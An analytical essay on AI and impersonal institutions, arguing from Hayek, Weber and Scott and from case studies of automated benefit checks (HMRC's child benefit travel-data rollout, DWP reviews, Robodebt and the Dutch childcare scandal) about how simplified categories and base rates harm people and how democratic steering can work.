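# AI, impersonal institutions and democratic control

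## Impersonal systems and what it means to steer them

An impersonal system is a large arrangement, such as a market or a bureaucracy, that coordinates strangers through general rules, prices or categories rather than personal ties. People take part in one when they buy bread, file a tax return or vote in a national election. Modern wealth and government depend on these systems, but people can also lose a job, a benefit or a home through them even when nobody involved wishes them harm.

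Firms and governments are now adding artificial intelligence to impersonal systems such as markets and bureaucracies, and some social scientists think AI is itself one. Either way, this raises the old political question of how far people can change the behavior of the systems they live under. Any answer depends on how markets, bureaucracies and elections worked before computers.

### Why personal ties are not enough

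In *Shoggoths amongst us*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) describes a pre-modern world in which people knew those who mattered to them, even if they feared or detested them. A peasant owed tribute to a squire, who owed loyalty to someone grander, and so on up to a monarch. Most trade was local, and long-distance merchants relied on relatives or on fairs where they could get to know one another.

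Ties like these carry a lot of knowledge between two people but very little beyond them. Gossip can more or less cover the 11,175 possible pairs in a village of 150 people, but a country of ten million has about 50 trillion. Passing messages along the chain is of limited help because each community describes things in its own way. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace the problem to the limits of the human mind. They follow Herbert Simon, who worked on both public administration and early AI and held that people can take in only a small part of a complicated world. In his view, people therefore settle for solutions that are good enough and build institutions that divide the remaining work among many people.

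Personal power can also be brutal. The economic historian Brad DeLong describes a case from the late Roman empire in Cato Unbound (2010). The emperor Justinian's government knew little about what happened in the countryside, and soldiers drifted into the private service of landlords. One landlord, Flavius Apion, who also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, had armed men who beat his tenants when they displeased him. Knowing exactly who had power over them did not protect the tenants.

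### Prices, offices and votes

The classic account of what markets do instead is *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945). It begins with knowledge that no planner can collect, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, which machine is idle, and which local price differs from prices elsewhere this week. A central office could gather statistics, but it would have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences.

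His example is tin. If a source of supply fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price goes up. Users buy less or switch to a substitute, which makes the substitute scarcer and sends its users looking for alternatives. Tens of thousands of people end up economising on tin in response to the price alone, although nobody ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know why it became scarcer.

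Hayek granted that the adjustments fall short of the economist's ideal, and that the mechanism works less well when prices are rigid. Prices can also leave out something important. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give the example of carbon emissions, whose harm market prices may not reflect until a state adds it, for instance with a carbon tax.

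A bureaucracy coordinates strangers through offices and rules. In *Bureaucracy*, the sociologist Max Weber (1921) described a system in which each office has a fixed area of authority. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials train for the work, do it full time, keep written files and hold public money separately from their own. They follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. Weber contrasted this with rule by personal favour, in which a king acts through companions and courtiers and grants privileges one at a time. He regarded permanent public offices as the exception in history, even among large empires.

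The anthology *The Anthropology of the State* reprints a passage in which Weber compares the vassal, who is loyal to a lord, with the official, who is loyal to "impersonal and functional purposes". He meant officials in companies as much as those in ministries. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) explains that Weber's account of bureaucracy is an ideal type, or model, so real offices are likely to match it only in part.

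Officials can apply general rules only if they can tell whom and what the rules apply to. An official who has never visited a village must be able to learn from records who lives there and what they own. James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, called this legibility. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) opens with the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, while several other nearby towns have their own Durham Roads. This causes locals no trouble, but an ambulance dispatcher needs to know which Durham Road a caller is on. The state's maps avoid the ambiguity by labelling the road Route 77.

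Surnames have a similar history. In Florentine territory, their use closely followed the reach of the state. When Florence tried to record its population for taxation in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside.

Scott's more worrying point is that people respond to the measurements. From the 1790s France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside and which were a decent proxy for size. Peasants then built and renovated houses with as few openings as possible, and by Scott's account the damage to rural health lasted about a century. He thinks large companies simplify at least as drastically as states do, since for them "simplification must pay".

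Mass democracy is the remaining one of the older impersonal systems. Communities once sent a local notable to bargain for them in parliament. Now, Farrell writes, citizens see themselves as members of one national public. Parties with national programmes combine their opinions, elections decide who governs, and polls give a rough picture of opinion between elections. The philosopher John Dewey hoped that people who share a problem could organise in this way and use the state's resources to solve it. Farrell adds that the process can also end in a tyranny of the majority, or in factions that cannot agree on what the public ought to have.

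In *Cognitive Democracy*, Farrell and Shalizi (2012) argued that democracy can solve problems better than markets or hierarchies because it can bring together people with very different perspectives. They qualified this claim with "potentially", which matters because a ballot records a voter's choice but not the reasons for it. Voters have to convey those reasons through argument, in parties, meetings and the press.

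### AI models as a further case

Prices, benefit categories and election results are all coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some information about something complex and discard the rest. Farrell and Shalizi take the term from complexity science and point out that animals use coarse-grainings too. Macaques exchange signals of submission, and from these signals the troop forms a rough consensus about who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every encounter. A society of millions needs coarse-grainings that work between strangers.

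They claim that AI models belong on the same list. A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large bodies of text to process and produce language. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until the network predicts well which piece of text comes next. The result is a statistical summary of the patterns in that text, which users can question in ordinary language. Developers then train the model further, partly on human ratings of its answers, to make it more helpful and less offensive. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. That person is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine, in the same sense that a buyer of tin is dealing with miners.

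Richard Danzig makes a similar comparison in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He writes that all three first reduce reality to narrow inputs, such as bits, entries on forms or prices, and then look for patterns in them.

The comparison seems right on its main point, that every such summary leaves something out (statistical models do worst on rare cases). It fits less well when somebody asks for reasons. Farrell notes that one can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision and make a plausible guess at the reasons for it. This is far harder with a language model.

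Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also make a stronger claim, which readers can judge separately from the comparison. They hold that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that more data and computing power will not change this. That looks more doubtful than the comparison. Officials already give language models open-ended tasks as "agents". Farrell and Shalizi report that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, did this, often with very bad results. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think AI could come to compete with people in nearly all mental work. A system can summarize human knowledge and also act on it, so the resemblance to markets does not settle how capable AI will become.

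Much of what follows concerns automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software makes or shapes so strongly that officials rarely depart from its output. The software need not be a language model, or AI in any strict sense. Many of the best-documented failures came from simple software, such as programs that matched records from two databases or applied one fixed formula to everybody.

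### Harm with and without intent

Farrell and Shalizi see both benefits and harms in impersonal systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that markets, bureaucracies and democracies make humans an "anthology intelligence", a phrase they borrow from DeLong, meaning a species that can apply the accumulated knowledge of many people to very large tasks. They also write that these systems regularly look monstrous to the people they harm, such as a worker whose job disappears because demand moved elsewhere, a claimant caught in an endless procedure, or a voter on the losing side of a majority. Farrell observes that Hayek accepted this about markets, which cannot take account of whether they crush the powerless, and thought nobody should try to change it.

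On Farrell and Shalizi's account, there is nobody inside a market or a present-day AI model to be malicious, although the word "monstrous" suggests malice. The people around such a system can be malicious, however. The essay retells the historian William Cronon's story of the nineteenth-century grain trade in Chicago. A national market needed buyers who could order grain without inspecting it, so the trade sorted grain into a few broad grades, and honest traders gained from knowing what they were buying. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, found they could blend good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt that someone was stealing from them, but they had trouble organising against the scheme because it looked technical and its bias was hard to explain.

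Broad grades would have cost some farmers money even if every elevator owner had been honest, because wheat at the top of a grade sells for the same price as wheat at the bottom. That loss could occur without anyone intending it, and finer grades would reduce it. But owners blended wheat deliberately, and finer grades alone would not stop them, because an owner who profits from mixing will look for gaps in the new scheme too. Stopping the blending requires inspectors, penalties, or a competing elevator.

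Kulveit and colleagues draw the same distinction on a much larger scale. They are concerned with a loss of human influence "without any coordinated power-seeking", which they separate from deliberate misuse of AI and from a small group using AI to gain power. Both the unplanned and the deliberate routes can lead to power concentration, in which control over important decisions shifts to fewer people or organisations and fewer others can block them. For example, competition may leave one firm in charge of something everybody needs without anyone planning it, or a minister may use a well-run tax office against political opponents. Voting the minister out would not reduce the firm's control, and if he stays, making the tax office more accurate may even help him misuse it.

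### What steering requires

Steering means changing what a system does by a collective decision, and being able to check that it changed. It has four requirements:

1. A public can form a demand. People have to notice a harm, connect it to a cause and find others who share it.
2. The demand becomes law, or some other binding rule.
3. The law changes what the system does in practice.
4. Someone can check the result, and does not depend for the facts on those whose conduct is in question.

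A failure at any one of these is enough. The farmers around Chicago had a grievance but struggled to turn it into a demand, because they could not say exactly how the grades hurt them. Florence in 1427 had an official order and registrars to carry it out, and its census still failed, largely because Tuscans guessed what it was for and dragged their feet. (They were resisting a state, of course. Companies and government departments can drag their feet over a law that citizens want.)

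Checks fail most easily when the people being checked supply the figures. Farrell and Shalizi describe how China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the growth statistics. False reporting did far more harm under Mao, when provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those reports, and more than 30 million people starved.

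Steering has nonetheless worked before, at least in part. Farrell and colleagues list institutions that tempered earlier systems, including libel law for print, election law for democracies, and deposit insurance and securities regulation for markets. These institutions varied in how well they worked and needed continual revision. They came about because people inside and outside the systems pushed for them over long periods.

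People influence institutions through explicit control and leverage. Explicit control is influence that they exert on purpose, for example by voting, suing, striking or boycotting. A passenger who votes for a councillor because the councillor promises to restore a bus route is exercising explicit control. Leverage is influence that people have because an institution needs their work, taxes, spending or obedience. If the bus company raises wages because too few drivers apply, the drivers have leverage, even though none of them has asked for anything. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same distinction, and their hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is that people lose both kinds of influence step by step as AI replaces their participation. A strike depends on both kinds, because the drivers stop work on purpose, but the stoppage hurts the company only for as long as it cannot run the buses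 without them.

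## Why simplified categories harm the people they do not fit

People can vote, sue or strike over a harm only after they have noticed it and identified its cause. That is difficult when the cause is a category, because categories look like technical details and most people fit them well enough.

The harm usually begins when an office that cannot look at every case in full chooses a category or a score. The office records the facts needed to apply it, discards the rest, and sorts people by what it has kept. It then makes mistakes about the people for whom one of the discarded facts mattered most.

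### How a grade moves money

The grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago graded wheat rather than people, but its grades still cost farmers money. To use invented numbers, suppose that wheat with a quality score above 60 gets the better grade and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while anything lower sells for 90 cents. One farmer brings 1,000 bushels that score 68 and gets $1,000. Another brings 1,000 bushels that score 56 and gets $900. The elevator owner mixes the two loads, and the mixture scores 62. He can now sell all of it at the better grade for $2,000, which is $100 more than he paid the farmers.

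That $100 comes from information the grade left out. The first farmer was paid nothing for the eight points by which his wheat exceeded the minimum, and the owner used those points to bring the second farmer's wheat up to grade. The final buyer got wheat that met the grade.

Farmers struggled to organise against the blending because each farmer knew only his own load and its grade, while the mixing took place inside the elevator. To complain effectively, he also had to argue about how wide a grade should be, which sounds like a question for experts.

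### Why statistical models do worst on rare cases

Somebody wrote down the boundaries of the grain grades. A statistical model gets its boundary from past cases, and developers usually train it to make the average error as small as possible. For two groups of claimants, A and B, the average works out as follows:

average error = (share of A × error rate in A) + (share of B × error rate in B)

Suppose group A makes up 99% of claimants and group B 1%, and a model gets 5% of A and 10% of B wrong. Its average error is 5.05%. If an adjustment reduces the error rate to 4% in A but raises it to 60% in B, the average falls to 4.56%. Training therefore favours the adjustment, although the model now gets most of group B wrong.

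Rare groups also supply fewer examples for a model to learn from. Developers can give those examples more weight or collect more of them, and a flexible model with enough data can learn both the majority's pattern and the rare group's. But developers have to know that the group exists, and somebody has to have recorded the fact that sets it apart. The model's output may not show that a case is unlike anything in its training data.

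*Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), by the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, compares algorithms with "street-level bureaucrats", the police officers, judges and caseworkers who apply general policy to particular people. When a case arises that the policy's writers did not foresee, these officials can sometimes consider the policy's purpose and adjust the boundary between categories before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has. At best, its developers correct it after somebody reports the mistake, which is too late for the person it misclassified.

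The contrast depends on the official having the time, experience and authority to depart from the usual answer. Many offices do not give their staff all three.

### When most of the people flagged have done nothing wrong

Even a test that works equally well for every group can flag mostly innocent people if what it detects is rare. Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 benefit claims, or 20,000, are wrong, and that a test catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It catches 16,000 wrong claims, misses 4,000, and flags 49,000 correct ones, so about three quarters of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

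In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are wrong, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake, then:

share of flagged claims that are correct = (1 − *p*)*f* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The answer depends heavily on *p*. If 10% of claims were wrong, the same test would flag 80,000 wrong claims and 45,000 correct ones, and the share of flagged claims that were correct would drop to 36%. A test that did well on a batch of suspicious claims can therefore do much worse on claims in general.

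A minister could truthfully say that the test in the first example gives the right answer for almost 95% of claims. That figure is of little use to the 49,000 people. It matters more to them whether a flag leads to a quick second look or to the loss of their income.

### The UK child benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it. After the first claim, HMRC may not hear from them again until the child turns 16, so payments to a family that has moved abroad can go on for years.

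In 2024 HMRC tried to find such families by sending the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office checked them against airline data and told HMRC which ones seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC investigated 4,183 matches and confirmed 2,245 (54%) as ineligible. The other 1,938 were only about 1% of the eligible people in the sample, but they made up 46% of the matches. So the base-rate problem can be serious even when a test makes far fewer mistakes than the one in the example above.

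During the pilot, experienced staff checked each person's records in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax, before contacting them. If the records showed continuing work in the UK, they dropped the case. HMRC removed this step when it extended the checks in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and it considered the PAYE check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, each as soon as it opened an enquiry into them.

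The travel data left out decisive facts. It recorded the intention to travel, so a family that cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights. Michael Boylan, whom the same outlet interviewed for *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, had flown to France with his family and come back by ferry. He pointed out that officials scan passports at the port, but the ferry crossing was not in the data HMRC used. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people can fly out from a local airport and return through Ireland across the land border.

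The time period was also wrong. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout went back five years. HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had started. Some parents came under suspicion over absences from before their child was born.

The early figures overstated how often the checks went wrong. According to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), HMRC told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants by the end of December, with 5,600 enquiries still open. In March it corrected itself. Its letter, which Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises, gave a figure of 13,700 eligible claimants and explained that the earlier data had wrongly included cases HMRC never opened. The National Audit Office has a later count,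 from April 2026, based on HMRC data that it did not audit:

| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC confirmed as eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| HMRC cleared after a PAYE check | 5,327 | 22% |
| HMRC confirmed as ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Enquiry still open | 628 | 3% |

About 59% of those who lost their payments were eligible, or at least HMRC treated them as eligible. The interim figures would have looked bad even without the recording error, because eligible parents had a reason to reply quickly. By the end of December, HMRC had finished 93% of the eligible cases but only 10% of the ineligible ones.

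Even the April figures could be wrong in either direction. HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 9,010 may include parents who were entitled to the money.

The PAYE row seems to me the most informative part of the table, because HMRC already held the records that cleared those 5,327 people.

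It could have looked at them before stopping the payments. Instead, many parents had to prove where they lived, and those who had travelled to most of Europe received a 14-page form with 73 questions.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, since staff opened the enquiries and weighed the evidence. That is a fair account of the final decisions but less convincing for the suspensions. HMRC's early checks removed only 5% of the matches it received, and every enquiry that staff opened in this rollout led to an immediate suspension, so a match was nearly always enough to stop payments once staff reached the case.

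HMRC stopped opening new enquiries within weeks, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal went on for years. When HMRC resumed them in March 2026, it brought back the early PAYE check, added ferry and rail data, and gave parents a month to reply before it suspended payments. The month to reply protects even people who are still wrongly flagged. However, the PAYE check does not cover the self-employed.

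The checks did find thousands of ineligible claims, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a much larger set of checks on Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) covers 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. Reviewers found an error in 243,600 of them (21%), including cases where DWP had paid too little. The share with an error fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024–25, while the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 to about 924,000.

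The other 906,000 or so reviews found nothing wrong, but they still took up claimants' time and worried them. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports findings by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, that claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, often including years-old documents, and risk losing the benefit if they fail.

DWP is now testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The 21% figure predates that disclosure, so it is a baseline for the model, not a measure of how well it works. A model that doubled the share of reviews that find an error could help claimants, because DWP could find as many errors with half the reviews. But DWP built up this programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, and it may prefer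 to keep the number of reviews high and find more errors.

DWP says its staff will always make the decisions on selected cases, but the selection itself may still be unfair. The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A careful reviewer can clear these people, but only after they have gone through the review.

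### How sorting changes what people do

People often change their behaviour once they know how an institution sorts them, as French peasants did when they built houses with fewer windows to avoid a tax. They may also dispute a category or come to see themselves in its terms. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that people can respond in these ways only if they can see the category. Machine learning can put people into unnamed groups, and move them to another group when their behaviour changes, without their knowledge.

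The main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely used characteristics such as race, sex and marital status, and many refused to lend in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods. This "redlining" was visible on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to scores for individual borrowers. Some newer models use the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Racial gaps can persist in individual scores, but rejected borrowers cannot easily identify others to organise with and may not know which facts counted.

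DWP keeps some of its model's criteria confidential to stop people from gaming them. The worry is reasonable, since the elevator owners gamed grades they understood well. But secrecy also prevents honest claimants from spotting and challenging a bad criterion. A legal right to an explanation would have to deal with both problems.

Sorting can also distort the evidence an office later learns from. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows DWP feeding the results of reviews back into an algorithm that scores new claims. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each have an error rate of 5%, but DWP reviews 1,000 people in the first group and 200 in the second. It will find about 50 errors in the first and 10 in the second. Developers who count errors without allowing for the number of reviews will conclude that the first group is five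 times as risky, and the model's scores will lead to still more reviews of that group.

Random reviews guard against this, since they show how common errors are among people the model would have ignored. DWP began its programme with randomly selected cases. Its *TCR Update* (2022) describes a plan to find "the most lucrative" by comparing those cases with ones its risk rules had picked.

### Where human judgement does worse

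Officials who look at each case themselves can be very inconsistent. In the federal immigration court in Miami, Colombian asylum seekers had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another, as Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). Differences between the applicants are unlikely to account for most of that gap.

Ordinary administration also makes mistakes on a large scale. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that DWP, after issuing flawed guidance, wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having received too much carer's allowance and pursued some for debts they did not owe. Official errors across the benefits system led to underpayments of £1.2 billion in 2024–25. Algorithms should therefore be compared with real offices rather than with a perfect caseworker,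 though these figures are not evidence that an algorithm would have done better.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model trained on arrests in New York City with the judges who had made the bail decisions. In a simulation, following the model could have reduced what the paper counted as crime, mainly failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people before trial, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

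The comparison was incomplete, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers addressed this by using differences between strict and lenient judges. Still, bail suits an algorithm unusually well, because courts face the same question many thousands of times and soon learn whether a released defendant returned to court. The child benefit checks had no such independent outcome to be tested against, since HMRC itself decided who counted as ineligible and treated a failure to reply as a reason to stop paying.

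Models can also be useful where their mistakes do little harm. DWP uses one to predict which child maintenance arrangements are likely to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports DWP's estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. When the model is wrong, a caseworker will probably step in unnecessarily, but no family loses its income because of the flag.

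Language models may reduce the loss of information. Farrell and Fourcade argue that machine learning discards much less information than older bureaucratic categories did, because it can sort people into far narrower groups. A language model could go further and read a claimant's letters, bank statements and call notes without first reducing them to a few fields. If a parent had written that the family came home by ferry, the model could use that fact even if no form had a box for it.

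This argument is plausible, but it is not evidence that such a model makes fairer decisions. The model may overlook the sentence about the ferry or give it too little weight, and it may answer differently when an official rewords the question. It also cannot take into account facts that are missing from the file. A fair test would give the same files to caseworkers, a simple scoring model and a language model, and have independent reviewers establish the right answers by contacting the claimants. It would need many unusual cases, because a model could score well on average and still fail in those cases, where failures matter most.

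## How an automated error becomes a debt or a conviction

Some public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain kept acting on bad records for years, unlike HMRC with its child benefit checks. Some of the people those bodies accused lost their savings, homes or reputations.

How much damage a wrong match does depends largely on what the office does next. In the worst cases the error passes through six stages:

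1. Software compares two records and reports a discrepancy.
2. The office treats the discrepancy as proof of wrongdoing, when it is only a reason to look further.
3. It sends a notice that does not explain how it arrived at its figure.
4. The accused person has to disprove the claim, often with documents that are years old.
5. The office starts collecting before anyone independent has heard an appeal.
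6. The staff who deal with the person cannot change the result.

### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia's government ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, designed and operated the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, investigated both departments and made 57 recommendations. Its overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme calculated a debt.

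Australian law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people got help in the weeks when they needed it. But the tax office held only the total each employer had reported. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole financial year, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims benefits only in the second half of the year and truthfully declares no income. Her employer reports paying her $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

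To see the debt this creates, take some invented benefit rules. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, the first $150 of income makes no difference, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents:

benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (income − 150)

The woman was correctly paid $600 a fortnight. On an income of $1,000 she would have been entitled to only $175, so the software counts the other $425 as an overpayment. She owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayments add up to $5,525, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises this to $6,077.50.

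The annual total cannot distinguish her from someone who cheated. A person who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, and hid it while claiming in the second half, would have the same records but would really owe the $5,525. Payslips or the dates of the job would distinguish the two cases. Averaging her income over the 13 fortnights she worked gives $2,000 a fortnight and no debt, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

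Averaging works for people with steady wages, but Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Commission, explained in an article for Austaxpolicy that many benefit recipients do not have them. Averaging is especially likely to give the wrong result for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### From the letter to the debt collector

Human Services had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year, compliance officers read the roughly 20,000 files that looked most suspicious and contacted the recipients. If that did not settle the matter, they required the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's total as enough to raise a debt unless the recipient disproved it. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week.

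The first letter told people to go online and check their employer's figure. Officials had left out the compliance division's phone number so that recipients would use the website. Some people logged on and confirmed the figure because it was what they had earned that year. Nobody had warned them that the software would spread it over fortnights when they had not worked.

Others never saw the letter, because the department wrote to addresses that could be several years old. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. At that rate, even if everyone who made contact cleared themselves, 600 of every 1,000 people with a wrong match would still get a debt. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

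People who tried to contest a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so it was hard to know what to dispute. The department deducted money from current benefits, sent debt collectors after former recipients and could take their tax refunds. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector.

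Staff could do little for people who got through to them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission describing the software as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. Managers told compliance officers to send people back to the website.

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, just under $2,000 each on average, and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. It had no lawful basis for claiming this money, but an unknown number of people had in fact been overpaid, since irregular earnings are easy to misreport.

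The harm went beyond money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

### Five years of warnings

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times sets out the main warnings and what became of them:

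| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the way of assessing income would stay the same |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Welfare groups and journalists described wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
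| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman asked about the scheme's legal basis | Social Services gave him an untrue explanation, and ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members set debts aside because averaging could not prove them | Human Services corrected those debts and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in draft advice that the method was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it |
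| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data alone could not establish a debt | In November the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone |

The tribunal cases are especially troubling because a person who understood the calculation and had the confidence to challenge it could win, yet the department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the next person had to start again. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department similarly tried to avoid a ruling by recalculating the debt as zero. A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, finally produced a court declaration against averaging.

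### What happened to the officials and the victims

The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

Officials faced penalties much more slowly. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that in June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. By then the Public Service Commissioner had found that seven current or former public servants had breached their duties. Those still serving could face penalties ranging from a reprimand to demotion.

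The National Anti-Corruption Commission later decided to investigate after all. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both have retired. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because a criminal court could not admit some of the key evidence.

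The report cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later became prime minister. He took 51 social services proposals to a Cabinet committee in that budget round, and the committee relied mainly on short summaries from the finance department. The investigators accepted that he had trusted his officials' assurance that the scheme needed no new law. They also stressed that serious maladministration is not the same as corruption, so clearing someone of corruption does not mean that they did their job well.

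The investigators heard witnesses in private, so the public has had to take some of this on trust. An opinion piece in Independent Australia argues that the investigators had the discretion to hold public hearings and should have done so.

### Dutch childcare benefits: the whole amount for a small mistake

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the final amount later. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters. Parents' debts were so large mainly because officials interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the right to the entire year's allowance.

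Suppose childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parent pays €2,000. The parent has receipts for only €1,700 of that €2,000. Under a proportionate rule, the allowance would cover five sixths of the €11,700 in recognised costs, or €9,750, and the parent would repay €250. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay the full €10,000, which is 40 times as much. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld this rule until October 2019.

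From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for risk and passed the highest-scoring ones to officials for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the officials did not learn why the files they received had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Many other victims lost their payments without the model's involvement, because officials suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to all of its customers.

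A recent court case shows how such debts grow. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, part of it rightly. It deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare allowances. From 2017 to 2022 it also took money from her wages, which left her with €1,359 out of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute. She later received €197,092 in compensation and said all of it went on debts. A court in The Hague has now held the state liable to her three children as well, although it called the family's case exceptional.

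Parliament investigated twice. The first inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), criticised ministers, tax officials, parliament itself and the courts, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A broader inquiry into fraud policy ended in 2024 with *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), which warned that something similar could happen again.

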